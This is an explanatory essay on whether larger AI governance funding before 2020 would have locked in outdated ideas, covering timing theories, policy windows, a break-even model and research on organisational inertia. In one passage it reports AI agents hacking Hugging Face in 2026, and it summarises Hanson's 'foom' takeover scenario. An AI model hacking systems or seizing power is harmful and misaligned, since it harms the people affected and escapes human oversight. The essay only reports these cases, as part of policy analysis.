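# Would Large AI Governance Funding Before 2020 Have Locked In Outdated Ideas About AI?

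## The question and the two answers

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the work of studying or influencing them. Before 2020, philanthropic foundations spent little on it. Governments gave it only intermittent attention until 2023, when the success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made it a higher priority in Washington, London and Brussels within months.

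If funders had spent several times more on AI governance between about 2015 and 2020, would the field have been better or worse placed in 2023? "Better placed" means, roughly, having more people whom officials trusted and could call on, and more proposals that fitted the technology that worried governments by then. A foundation that held money back in 2017 could still spend most of it in 2023, so early grants should be compared with later ones made by people who had seen ChatGPT, not with no grants at all.

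Donors may soon face a similar choice on a larger scale. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

### From deep learning to ChatGPT

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, adjusts large networks of simple computing units until they perform a task well. It became widely known in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky used such a network to win an image-recognition contest. Digitopoly's *Misapplied metaphors in AI policy* (2019) recounts how mainstream researchers had resisted Hinton's approach for years.

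Philanthropy concerned with the risks of AI followed soon after. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, entered the field in 2015. That December, *Pentagon Seeks $12-$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research* (Conn, 2015) listed three sums: $15 million for a new Leverhulme centre on the future of intelligence, $1 billion for the launch of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and the Pentagon's request. The headline overstates the amount meant for AI weapons, since the Reuters report that Conn quotes describes a wider programme of war gaming, experiments and new military technology. But the article still gives a fair idea of the proportions, and it suggests that weapons were the AI danger that came first to mind in 2015.

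Some of the largest AI-related gifts of those years paid for computer science. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* lists $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman for a college of computing at MIT in 2018, and $125 million from Paul Allen for his own AI research institute.

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design used in modern language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text and can perform many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each. A participant in a 2023 online discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, recalled that GPT-3 surprised most people.

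OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The political response peaked at the end of 2023, and *The Year of Governance*, an online timeline, lists the dates. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. On 8 December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, a law first drafted before ChatGPT's release.

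### Framings, capacity and policy windows

A framing is a way of defining a problem, and it largely determines who should work on it. If the problem is a weapon that picks its own targets, a funder looks for arms-control diplomats and humanitarian lawyers. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), whose text dates from January 2017, describes a heated debate over whether to ban "killer robots" outright. This pre-LLM framing was one of several common before about 2020. Others centred on driverless cars or biased algorithms. Many concerned narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as scoring criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

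Some early framings were broader than others. Some researchers worried about a single machine far more intelligent than people. Open Philanthropy worried about "transformative AI", software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* it deliberately left open what kind of system that would be. A framing this broad does not easily become outdated, but it gives governments little to act on.

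Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because it is hard to change, even after better options appear. For example, a university that endowed a permanent chair in the law of driverless cars in 2017 would still have that chair in 2023, even if its students and the local legislature had become more interested in other questions.

General-purpose capacity covers the skills, contacts, reputation and institutions that people can apply to whichever AI problem turns out to matter. For example, a participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 strategic plan on AI. In early 2019, Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Knowing how a federal plan is written is useful however the AI problem is defined. Agenda-specific work, such as drafting treaty language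 on autonomous weapons, keeps its value only while one definition of the problem holds. Redirection means moving existing staff or organisations from an old agenda to a new one.

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea of a policy window in 1984. He started from an older "garbage can" model of organisations, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises. In this model, problems, decision makers and decisions drift separately, along with "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon saw three streams. In the problem stream, people come to regard some situation as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. A window is an often brief chance to join all three,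 as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in their survey of research on the framework.

ChatGPT opened such a window. It changed the problem stream almost overnight, and the mood followed. The policy stream could not change as fast, because the proposals available in early 2023 depended on who had been working on what in the years before. In Kingdon's account, the proposals available when a window opens need not be good ones.

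### The lock-in argument

The lock-in argument is the claim that large early funding would have fixed staff and agendas on pre-LLM framings, and so done little good, or harm, by 2023. It needs four premises:

1. Early money buys the agendas then on offer.
2. Staff and organisations keep those agendas.
3. They keep them until 2023.
4. The result is worse than waiting.

No one appears to have published the whole argument. Parts of it have support in print, mostly from people who favoured early funding.

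Evidence for the first premise comes from inside Open Philanthropy. Dewey (2017), then its program officer for AI risk, said in a talk that nobody there was really sure how to build a field of AI strategy. According to Dewey, the field had no natural academic home, it was unclear where to find the people, and grants so far were "pretty scattered and experimental". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, also described scholarly attention to the subject as "negligible", even though government and business leaders were asking for guidance. Neither concluded that funders should wait. But a donor with five times the budget and the same doubts would probably have given much of its money to groups that already had programmes, which in 2016 were about weapons, cars and algorithms.

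Both sides agree that such agendas would become outdated. One participant in the 2023 discussion, defending the field against criticism that it was unprepared, said that any plan for public outreach "would go stale every couple of years".

Nobody seems to have argued for the second and third premises in the context of AI governance. They are claims about how organisations behave, so their support has to come from research on organisations and from the record of the early groups. The third premise also requires more than a short delay, because an institute that started in 2018 and kept to its old subject for two years would still have changed in time.

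The fourth premise has two versions. In the mild one, the early money was wasted, which is worse than waiting because the same sum could have done something in 2023. In the severe one, early work did damage. Open Philanthropy's account of its grants uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would make the outcome better or worse. Suppose a grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If it instead has a 40% chance of the same benefit, a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of producing nothing, its expected value halves to 20 units, even though it is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

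Premature advocacy can cause such harm by pressing for attention or rules before the technology or the political conditions make the request credible or well aimed. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, makes the fullest published case that this happened. Leicht argues that advocates used the danger of AI-designed pathogens to make the risk vivid, which led some decision makers to see it as more urgent than the facts supported. The advocates then lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk. The push for binding rules also united opponents, especially in California, and they will be able to organise faster next time.

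Leicht's argument may not apply to 2017, because it concerns campaigns for regulation from 2022 to 2024, after the window had opened, and such campaigns are only one of the things a funder can pay for. Leicht's remedy is to build expert public institutions first and leave the contentious rules for later, which fits the adaptation argument better than the lock-in argument.

### The adaptation argument

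The adaptation argument is the claim that early staff and institutions would have turned to LLMs and had more influence in 2023 than newcomers could. Its premises are these:

1. Much of what money buys is general-purpose.
2. Organisations redirect.
3. Experience and contacts take years to build.
4. When a window opens, the people already present have the most influence.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), published two years before ChatGPT was released, contrasts two views of what research funding is for. On the "product model", a funder pays for written answers to specific questions, as with research towards a vaccine. On the "field building model", most of the value lies in what the research leaves behind: more competent researchers, networks, credibility for people with thoughtful views, and places to train junior researchers. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value lies outside the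 written product.

In explaining that figure, Dafoe concedes that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much depends on details nobody can foresee. But he argues that the people who tried to write one will have learned enough about the problem to produce a better plan once the situation is clear, provided that those in power trust them enough to involve them. He therefore doesn't think early funding is wasted just because early answers become outdated.

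Dafoe offers no calculation for the 80%, and he was a leading figure at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which relied partly on such grants. The essay's date counts in its favour, because in September 2020 he could not have tailored it to what happened in 2023.

Dewey supported the third premise by comparing two worlds. In one, powerful AI arrives by surprise and hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about it. In the other, professionals have worked on it for years and criticised each other's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second world.

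The main evidence for the second and fourth premises comes from Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy. In the organization's annual review in early 2024, Berger wrote that many grantees had been "well-prepared" for the policy debate of 2023, and that policymakers would have been slower to act without the early grants. Berger was assessing Open Philanthropy's own grants, and did not establish that the policymakers' actions were good ones. Berger also gave a counterexample in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025, recalling that Open Philanthropy had supported biosecurity groups before COVID-19. The pandemic was as large an opportunity for reform as that field could expect, yet most of the necessary reforms did not follow.

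In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) says that spending on technical safety research had been "too slow". The remark is not about governance before 2020, so it does not show a funder conceding the case for more early money there.

Simple arithmetic shows where the two arguments differ. Let *g* be the share of early spending that buys general-purpose capacity, and *r* the share of the remainder that is redirected in time. The share still stuck in 2023 is then (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*). If *g* is 80%, borrowing Dafoe's figure loosely, and half of the rest is redirected, 10% is stuck. The severe version of lock-in then requires that 10% to do more harm than the other 90% does good. If *g* is 30% and only a fifth of the rest is redirected, 56% is stuck. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity.

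The sum also treats the two kinds of spending as separate, which makes the adaptation argument look stronger than it is. Reputation and access belong to people who have their own views about AI. If an expert on autonomous weapons is advising a minister in 2023 and still thinks weapons are the main issue, general-purpose capacity has made the old framing more influential. Incumbents' influence therefore supports the adaptation argument only if the incumbents have changed their minds.

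### Judging a history that did not happen

No direct test of either argument exists, because nobody can rerun the years from 2015 to 2023 with five times the money for AI governance. Dewey made the same point about the funder's position: "you don't really get to run several experiments".

The remaining evidence is indirect. Theories of timing identify the conditions under which acting early is worthwhile, but not whether those conditions held for AI. Research on organisations gives some idea of how often they change direction, but it mostly covers businesses and universities, which differ from a small think tank living on grants. Grant records show what donors' money bought, but not what another $100 million would have bought. The extra money might well have bought worse work, since a funder with little money and many doubts can turn down weak applicants. Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach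 to AI Safety and Security* that the early grants deliberately gave recipients substantial flexibility, so even if those recipients later adapted well, their record is only a rough guide to how a larger and less selective programme would have fared. Groups that closed are also easier to overlook than groups that survived. Cases from other technologies can be followed from beginning to end, but there are few of them, and historians tend to write about the dramatic ones.

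Hindsight makes it harder to judge early framings fairly. Now that we know language models came next, a 2017 report on driverless cars looks like a mistake. A participant in the 2023 discussion objected to this kind of judgement, saying "there are so many possible worlds we might have incorrectly prepared for". It is fairer to consider separately whether a framing was reasonable given what people knew at the time and whether it turned out to be useful. Focusing on driverless cars in 2016, for example, could have been reasonable even if it didn't turn out to be useful.

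The verdict also depends on when someone gives it. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* argues that an agreement to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons would set a precedent for avoiding a wider race in AI. If so, the people who worked on weapons were practising on a smaller version of the later problem. In 2023, worries about machines that act on their own could seem remote from the chatbots of the time. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers. Redwood Research was one of the two main groups that OpenAI called in to analyse the breach. Smith reports that Open Philanthropy had helped to get Redwood started.

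## What theories of timing say about acting early

Researchers were already debating in 2014 when to work on risks from AI, so the events of 2023 could not have influenced their answers. Most cared about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. They usually counted hours of work rather than dollars, but their reasoning also applies to grants, which mostly pay for people's time.

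### Ord's five effects

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because the further away a problem is, the harder it is to understand or to know how to work on. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI wasn't the greatest risk, that she chose the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Nobody could blame her for this, but she would have achieved more by waiting.

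Course setting favours acting early, because a change of direction is worth more the sooner it comes. Ord gives an example close to the lock-in argument, in which a movement may be training specialists in one risk when it should be training people who can work on anything.

Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Someone who takes a degree at 20 has more years to use it than someone who takes it at 50. Ord also counts political influence as self-improvement, along with anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

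Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people can do better for a while, because recruits bring in others, and Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting might yield a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart. A fivefold increase in funding would have carried that risk.

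Serial depth is the need to do some things in order. No number of builders can start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research is similar. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. If AI policy needs no more than that, a funder could have waited for GPT-3 in 2020 and still been ready for 2023.

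Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and just as plausible that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He gave no calculation for either figure. Taken at face value, they imply that even a fairly careless funder would do better to spend early. Suppose a dollar of early growth is worth 10, a dollar of early specific research is worth 0.1, and a dollar spent later is worth 1. A funder who spends early then breaks even with spending later by putting just over 9% of the money into growth. But this calculation treats the other 91% as mostly wasted, and leaves out the possibility that some of it does damage.

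Ord thinks general-purpose resources, such as influence, advocates and money, are "especially resistant to the nearsightedness problem" because people can apply them to whatever the final steps turn out to be. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth, skills and direction, and leaving most research on particular risks until afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so a funder who took his advice would have been building capacity until the policy window opened. The timing was partly luck, because Ord was planning for a longer wait, based on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040.

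Ord's claim is more convincing for money than for influence, since influential experts may keep their old views of the problem.

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett drew renewed attention to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can. Tremlett asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly since 2014, and polled readers on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One reader, Mjreard, thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced, and that people had repeatedly drained energy from good "growth engines". But Mjreard did not want to be too confident in criticising "a pretty marked success". Only a few readers explained their votes, so the discussion is weak evidence about which choice was right.

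### Capacity as a by-product of research

Ord's advice suggests that a funder can support general-purpose capacity separately from specific research. A reader objected in 2014 that a movement needs something to form around. The reader argued that interesting research attracts people who care about the subject, while talk about research mostly attracts people who like to talk. Trying concrete work, the reader added, also teaches people things they can't learn by planning. Ord had already conceded part of this by allowing for some early research on particular risks, to find out whether they are real, win academic respectability and keep a movement going.

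Dafoe makes a similar point when he contrasts the product model with the field-building model. He describes research as creating assets that somebody, such as a general, a chief executive or a head of state, later uses to make an important decision. These assets include written answers, but also trusted experts and a shared view of the dangers.

But Dafoe notes that even a funder who wants the other assets may do best to insist on good written research. Governments similarly award fellowships in basic science on the merits of the research, although they justify the spending by the trained people, networks and new businesses that come with it.

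The lock-in argument is harder to avoid if people become competent by working on particular questions. A funder trying to build competence in 2017 would then have had to choose some questions, and the obvious ones reflected pre-LLM ideas about AI. Someone who learned how regulators think by studying driverless cars would still have had that knowledge in 2023, but most of their contacts would have been people who worked on cars.

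Dafoe distinguished several pictures of the future: a single superintelligent machine, a varied "ecology" of AI systems, and a general-purpose technology like electricity that changes the economy and the balance of power. He couldn't tell which would matter most, so his remedy was a diverse portfolio of experts who could adapt. He compared the ideal field to a metropolis with many connections to computer science, social science and government, rather than an isolated island. Such a field is less exposed to one mistaken framing, but it costs more, and each part of it gets less attention.

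### Uncertain dates and unfamiliar machines

Ord's analysis says little about what to do when nobody knows the deadline. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to put numbers on that problem. He compared safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He multiplied three ratios:

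1. How likely the early date is compared with the late one.
2. How relevant today's work would be to each, allowing for nearsightedness.
3. How much total work the late problem will receive compared with the early one.

The third ratio matters because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, so an extra researcher adds more when few others are working on the problem. If AI comes early, only people already working on the problem can help, whereas many more will have had time to work on it if AI comes late.

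Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as one on the later problem, even though the early date was much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt then built a second model, in which work today attracts more work tomorrow and both problems grow exponentially. In this model, the value of working on a problem depends on how much work it has already received. This reversed the result, making the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. The inputs were also uncertain. Estimates of the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 instead of 10 reverses the first model's result.

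The calculation concerns technical safety and human-level AI, so it doesn't apply directly to grants for policy work. But its reasoning about scarcity, that an extra person should count for most in a small field, does apply. Relatively few people had worked on AI governance when the 2023 window opened, only eight years after the paper.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, funded a larger attempt. Its project page, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Revathi Kumar, 2016), lists a recommended grant of $119,670, a little under 2% of the $6.5 million awarded in the first round, according to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Cotton-Barratt proposed to model the value of safety projects aimed at different dates and different AI architectures (the basic designs of the systems). He planned to measure nearsightedness by looking at how well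 people had predicted the right responses to past challenges.

Such a measurement would have addressed the central question in the dispute over lock-in. Kumar lists more modest results: ideas presented at a one-day workshop in Oxford, informal models, and three outlines for a research agenda. A colleague, Max Dalton, also built a model of how money and staff produce progress, but it suited technical problems better than strategy, where results are hard to measure.

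*Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (Cotton-Barratt, January 2017) offered "framing, not answers". Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing two scenarios by multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of their leverage, meaning how much difference work can make in each. For example, a scenario that is a fifth as likely as another but offers ten times the leverage deserves twice the weight. He also gave three tests for choosing what to influence: people can affect it, it matters to the outcome, and they know which direction is good. A campaign for rules that may turn out to be harmful fails the third test because its sign is uncertain.

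The project also shows how nearsightedness can mislead people who are trying to allow for it. According to its summary, its researchers did not expect superintelligent systems to have the architectures then in use. In the accompanying article, Kumar gave the example of researchers who spend years making deep neural networks safe, only for a completely different design to replace those networks. But the systems that alarmed governments in 2023 were deep neural networks. The transformer was a new design within that family, so a funder who had avoided neural networks for fear of lock-in would have made a larger mistake than one who had funded work on them.

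People can also start too late. Twelve years after his first essay, Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates and not give up on slow projects such as founding organisations. A book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late to matter keeps 80% of its expected value. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world or at least doubling scientific progress is 2038. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* favoured concentrating on short timelines, partly because work done for an early deadline tends to remain useful if the deadline slips, while the reverse is less often true.

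### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2017 blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, and a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that acting early requires a special reason because, in general, people will know more about the problem later and will have more to spend on it if they save their resources.

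Hanson accepted one such reason in principle: "foom", a scenario in which a small team's AI improves itself so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. After that, nobody could correct a mistake, so only work done beforehand would be useful. Hanson thought this unlikely. Without foom, he expected law, competition, social norms and politics to keep AI systems in check, as they mostly do with companies and other organisations far more powerful than any individual.

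Hanson argued that the case for preparing early depends on how suddenly AI arrives. If AI is on average 200 years away and arrives all at once, it has about a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it arrives through many small advances, the date may vary by only 10% or so, and there will be plenty of warning. Hanson expected small advances because most innovation works that way. The speed of the best locomotives, for instance, rose fairly smoothly over time.

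Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked about field-building. Hanson answered by imagining people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. He said that it makes sense to build a field only shortly before someone needs it, and that building one far in advance "is crazy".

Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, traced much of the disagreement to different estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Hanson thought it was at least a century away, while AI researchers typically said about 50 years. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to the blog post, pointed out that some people who thought foom unlikely, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, still considered the work urgent. They might believe, for example, that the warning signs Hanson was waiting for had already appeared.

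ChatGPT came out a little over three years after the interview. Hanson was talking about human-level AI, not government attention. But if a policy field takes several years to build, his own rule implies that people should have started building one at about the time he advised against it.

His point about suddenness also applies to politics. Language models improved in steps that specialists could follow, from the transformer in 2017 to GPT-3 in 2020, but governments' attention jumped within months of ChatGPT's release. An organisation that wants to be useful after such a jump has to prepare without knowing when it will come, even if the technology advances smoothly.

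Hanson's worry about early warnings is harder to answer. He thought that if many people warned about AI before it was an acute problem, the public would learn to dismiss the warnings as scaremongering. Cotton-Barratt had raised a similar concern in 2015, though he thought people could guard against it. Governments acted quickly in 2023, which suggests that earlier warnings had not made them dismissive. That is only weak evidence about a world with five times the funding, where the warnings could have been much more prominent.

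### The Collingridge dilemma and radical optionality

Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that new technologies are hard to govern because "[w]hen change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this loss of control to groups with an interest in keeping the technology, which form as people adjust their lives and institutions to it.

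The dilemma supports both sides of the argument about early funding. If a technology becomes harder to control over time, waiting until 2023 to hire anyone was a mistake. But if little is known about it at the beginning, money spent in 2016 was likely to go to the wrong things. A field of research can also become entrenched, as a technology can, because its journals, professorships and annual conferences create a group of people who want it to continue.

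Collingridge's answer was to stop trying to predict better and to prefer decisions that people can reverse or correct. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from April 2026 by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, applies much the same idea to governments. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the capacity to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

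1. AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that matters so much to national security will need some government oversight.
4. The necessary institutions take years to build.

Their proposals include reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model testing and better pay for technical staff. They argue against early rules because rules are hard to change and governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built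 a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

If the fourth assumption also held before 2020, it supports the adaptation argument, because a donor who waited for ChatGPT would have started building too late. Winter and Bullock don't estimate how many years building takes. A donor could have waited until after GPT-3 to start if it takes two years, but not if it takes six.

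The essay also argues that almost any spending on capacity is justified, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. This holds only if the worst result is wasted money, which is why the essay separates capacity from restrictive rules, since those can do harm. But the separation isn't complete. The essay considers the objection that officials with new capacity may start to imagine problems that call for it, and replies that elected politicians should supervise them. Private foundations have no equivalent supervisor. A large advocacy staff hired in 2017 would have needed work to do before 2023, and advocacy was an obvious option.

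Capacity can also disappear. When Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July, a reader pointed to a recent Supreme Court decision that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it very difficult for the agency to build an expert staff.

### A break-even condition

A simple model shows how much redirection early funding needed to be better than waiting. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs.

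Let *a* be the share of early capacity that redirects by 2023, including capacity that was general-purpose from the start. Let *m* be the value of a redirected early dollar relative to a dollar first spent in 2023. Let *h* be the harm from each early dollar that does not redirect, on the same scale. Early spending wins if

*am* − (1 − *a*)*h* > 1,

which is the same as

*a* > (1 + *h*) / (*m* + *h*).

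Suppose a foundation spends $10 million in 2017, with *m* = 2 and *h* = 0.5. If 70% redirects, that $7 million is worth $14 million of spending in 2023, and the other $3 million does $1.5 million worth of harm. The net value is $12.5 million, which is better than waiting. If only half redirects, the net value is $7.5 million, and the foundation should have kept the money. The threshold is 60%. It changes with *m* and *h* as follows:

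| Harm per dollar not redirected | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| *h* = 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 14% |
| *h* = 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

If *m* is 1 or less, early spending can't do better than later spending, however well people adapt. So the adaptation argument holds only if early experience is worth more than the same money spent later and people are willing to change subject.

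A field's growth rate gives a rough idea of *m*. A field built with early money would double between 2017 and 2023 if it grew by 12% a year, and quadruple if it grew by 26%. Ord's tenfold gain would require growth of about 47% a year, which is a lot to expect over six years.

In the two earlier cases, 10% and 56% of early spending was stuck in 2023, so *a* is 90% and 44%. The first case passes every threshold in the table. The second fails when *m* is 2 and *h* is 0.5, but passes if *m* rises to 4. However, *m* and *h* probably rise together, because the contacts that make an adaptable expert more useful also make a stubborn one more harmful. With *m* at 4 and *h* at 2, the second case fails again.

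The model leaves out investment returns. At 5% a year after inflation, a dollar saved in 2017 is worth $1.34 in 2023, which raises the threshold from 60% to 74%. The model also assumes that a funder can spend all the saved money well in 2023. If good staff are scarce and only 60% of it can be spent well in time, the threshold falls from 60% to 44%, ignoring investment returns. The second correction may well be larger when every foundation is trying to hire the same few people.

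The model also leaves out some reasons to spend early. Work on biased algorithms could help people in 2018 whether or not it was relevant to ChatGPT, and a funder learns from early grants how to make better ones. The model doesn't cover the years after 2023 either, when both the skills and the mistakes of an early field would still matter.

Diminishing returns weaken the case for a very large early programme. If each doubling of a field's budget adds the same benefit, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, then in a fivefold increase the average extra dollar achieves only about 40% as much as the first. If *m* is 4 for the first extra dollar, it averages about 1.6 over the whole increase, and with *h* at 0.5 the threshold rises from 33% to 71%. Extra money in 2023 would also have had diminishing returns, but less steep ones, because the field was larger by then. A modest increase in early funding could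 therefore have been worthwhile even if a fivefold one was not.

Finally, the funder partly controls *a*. A young lawyer on a three-year fellowship can change subject when it ends, while an endowed chair commits the university to its subject permanently.

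## Research on how organisations and researchers change direction

A funder can offer a three-year fellowship instead of an endowed chair, but it can't control whether the fellow will want to change subject or whether the fellow's employer will agree. The lock-in argument assumes that most people and organisations would have kept their first agendas until 2023. Sociologists and economists have studied similar behaviour in start-ups, colleges, campaign groups and laboratories, and their results give a rough idea of how plausible that assumption is.

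### Imprinting and structural inertia

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features from the period in which they were founded. Founders build with the ideas, people and money available at the time, and much of what they build outlasts those conditions. Researchers now call this imprinting. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik wrote that it happens during a short period of unusual openness to outside influence, and that its effects persist after the surroundings change. They applied the idea to individual careers as well as organisations. They also wrote that such periods can recur during major transitions, and the release of ChatGPT may have started one.

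A hypothetical institute founded in 2016 to study risk scores used in criminal courts would have recruited criminal lawyers and statisticians, who would have helped choose later recruits. Its routines would have suited auditing a single algorithm. Its funder might have paid from a criminal-justice programme and expected results for defendants, and reporters would have called it when a judge relied on a bad score. The institute could still have moved to language models by 2023, but it would have needed different skills and methods, a willing funder and a new reputation.

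Michael Hannan and John Freeman suggested in 1984 why such organisations might be common. People prefer to deal with organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Both qualities depend on stable routines and clear authority, so the organisations that survive tend to be hard to change. According to *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), this theory of structural inertia ranks four features from hardest to easiest to change: mission, form of authority, core technology (including employees' skills) and marketing strategy.

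Hannan and Freeman gave the example of a university, which replaces its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily difficult to switch from the liberal arts to vocational training. In 1996, Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac tested a similar case using records from more than 600 American liberal arts colleges. Many had added professional or vocational courses as students' preferences changed, and they generally did not lose students or close as a result. Hannan and colleagues list 13 tests of the theory, on organisations from wineries to radio stations. Most of the researchers who ran them thought their results supported it.

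### Young firms that changed their founding model

The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began visiting young technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) analysed the 101 firms that supplied usable records of staff turnover. The median firm had about 40 employees, and the typical firm in the project was six years old, so they were roughly the size and age of a young think tank.

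The researchers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model he or she had started with, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. They coded the answers on three dimensions:

- what tied employees to the firm (love, interesting work or money)
- how the firm selected them (by skills, long-term potential or cultural fit)
- how it controlled their work (through peers, professional norms, formal procedures or direct supervision)

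Only 44% of the firms had kept their founding model on all three dimensions. Firms still run by a founder had changed less. Of these, 57% had changed nothing and 12% had changed two or more dimensions, compared with 23% and 40% of firms run by a later chief executive. But founding models had effects even after firms replaced them. In earlier work on the same firms, the founder's model predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators years later, while the current chief executive's model did not.

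Firms that changed their model lost more staff. Baron and colleagues predicted the square root of annual turnover. In their simplest calculation, this was 2.594 for a firm that had changed nothing, plus 0.66 for each dimension changed. That works out at turnover of about 7% for a firm that kept its whole model and 21% for one that changed all of it. (They report a gap of only 3.9 percentage points, because they squared the difference between the two predictions instead of squaring each one first.)

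The departures seem to have come mainly from long-serving staff. For each dimension changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share hired in the previous six months was 5.1 points higher. Among 54 firms with complete records, those with higher turnover later had slower revenue growth.

If policy organisations behave similarly, an institute that changes direction loses some of the people whose experience was the reason for funding it early. In the break-even condition, the change increases the share of money that is redirected but reduces the value of each redirected dollar. The field loses less than the institute does, because someone who leaves a think tank may go on to advise a minister. Staff also leave organisations that never change direction. At the sample's average turnover of 13% a year, only 43% of the people hired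 in 2017 would still have been there in 2023.

Baron and colleagues could not tell when a firm had changed its model, so high turnover might have caused the change. Hannan and colleagues dealt with this by following the firms until June 2001 and counting only failures after the project had sampled them. Of 154 firms, 28 failed. Changing the founding model roughly tripled a surviving firm's chance of failing in any given month. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the model made no appreciable difference.

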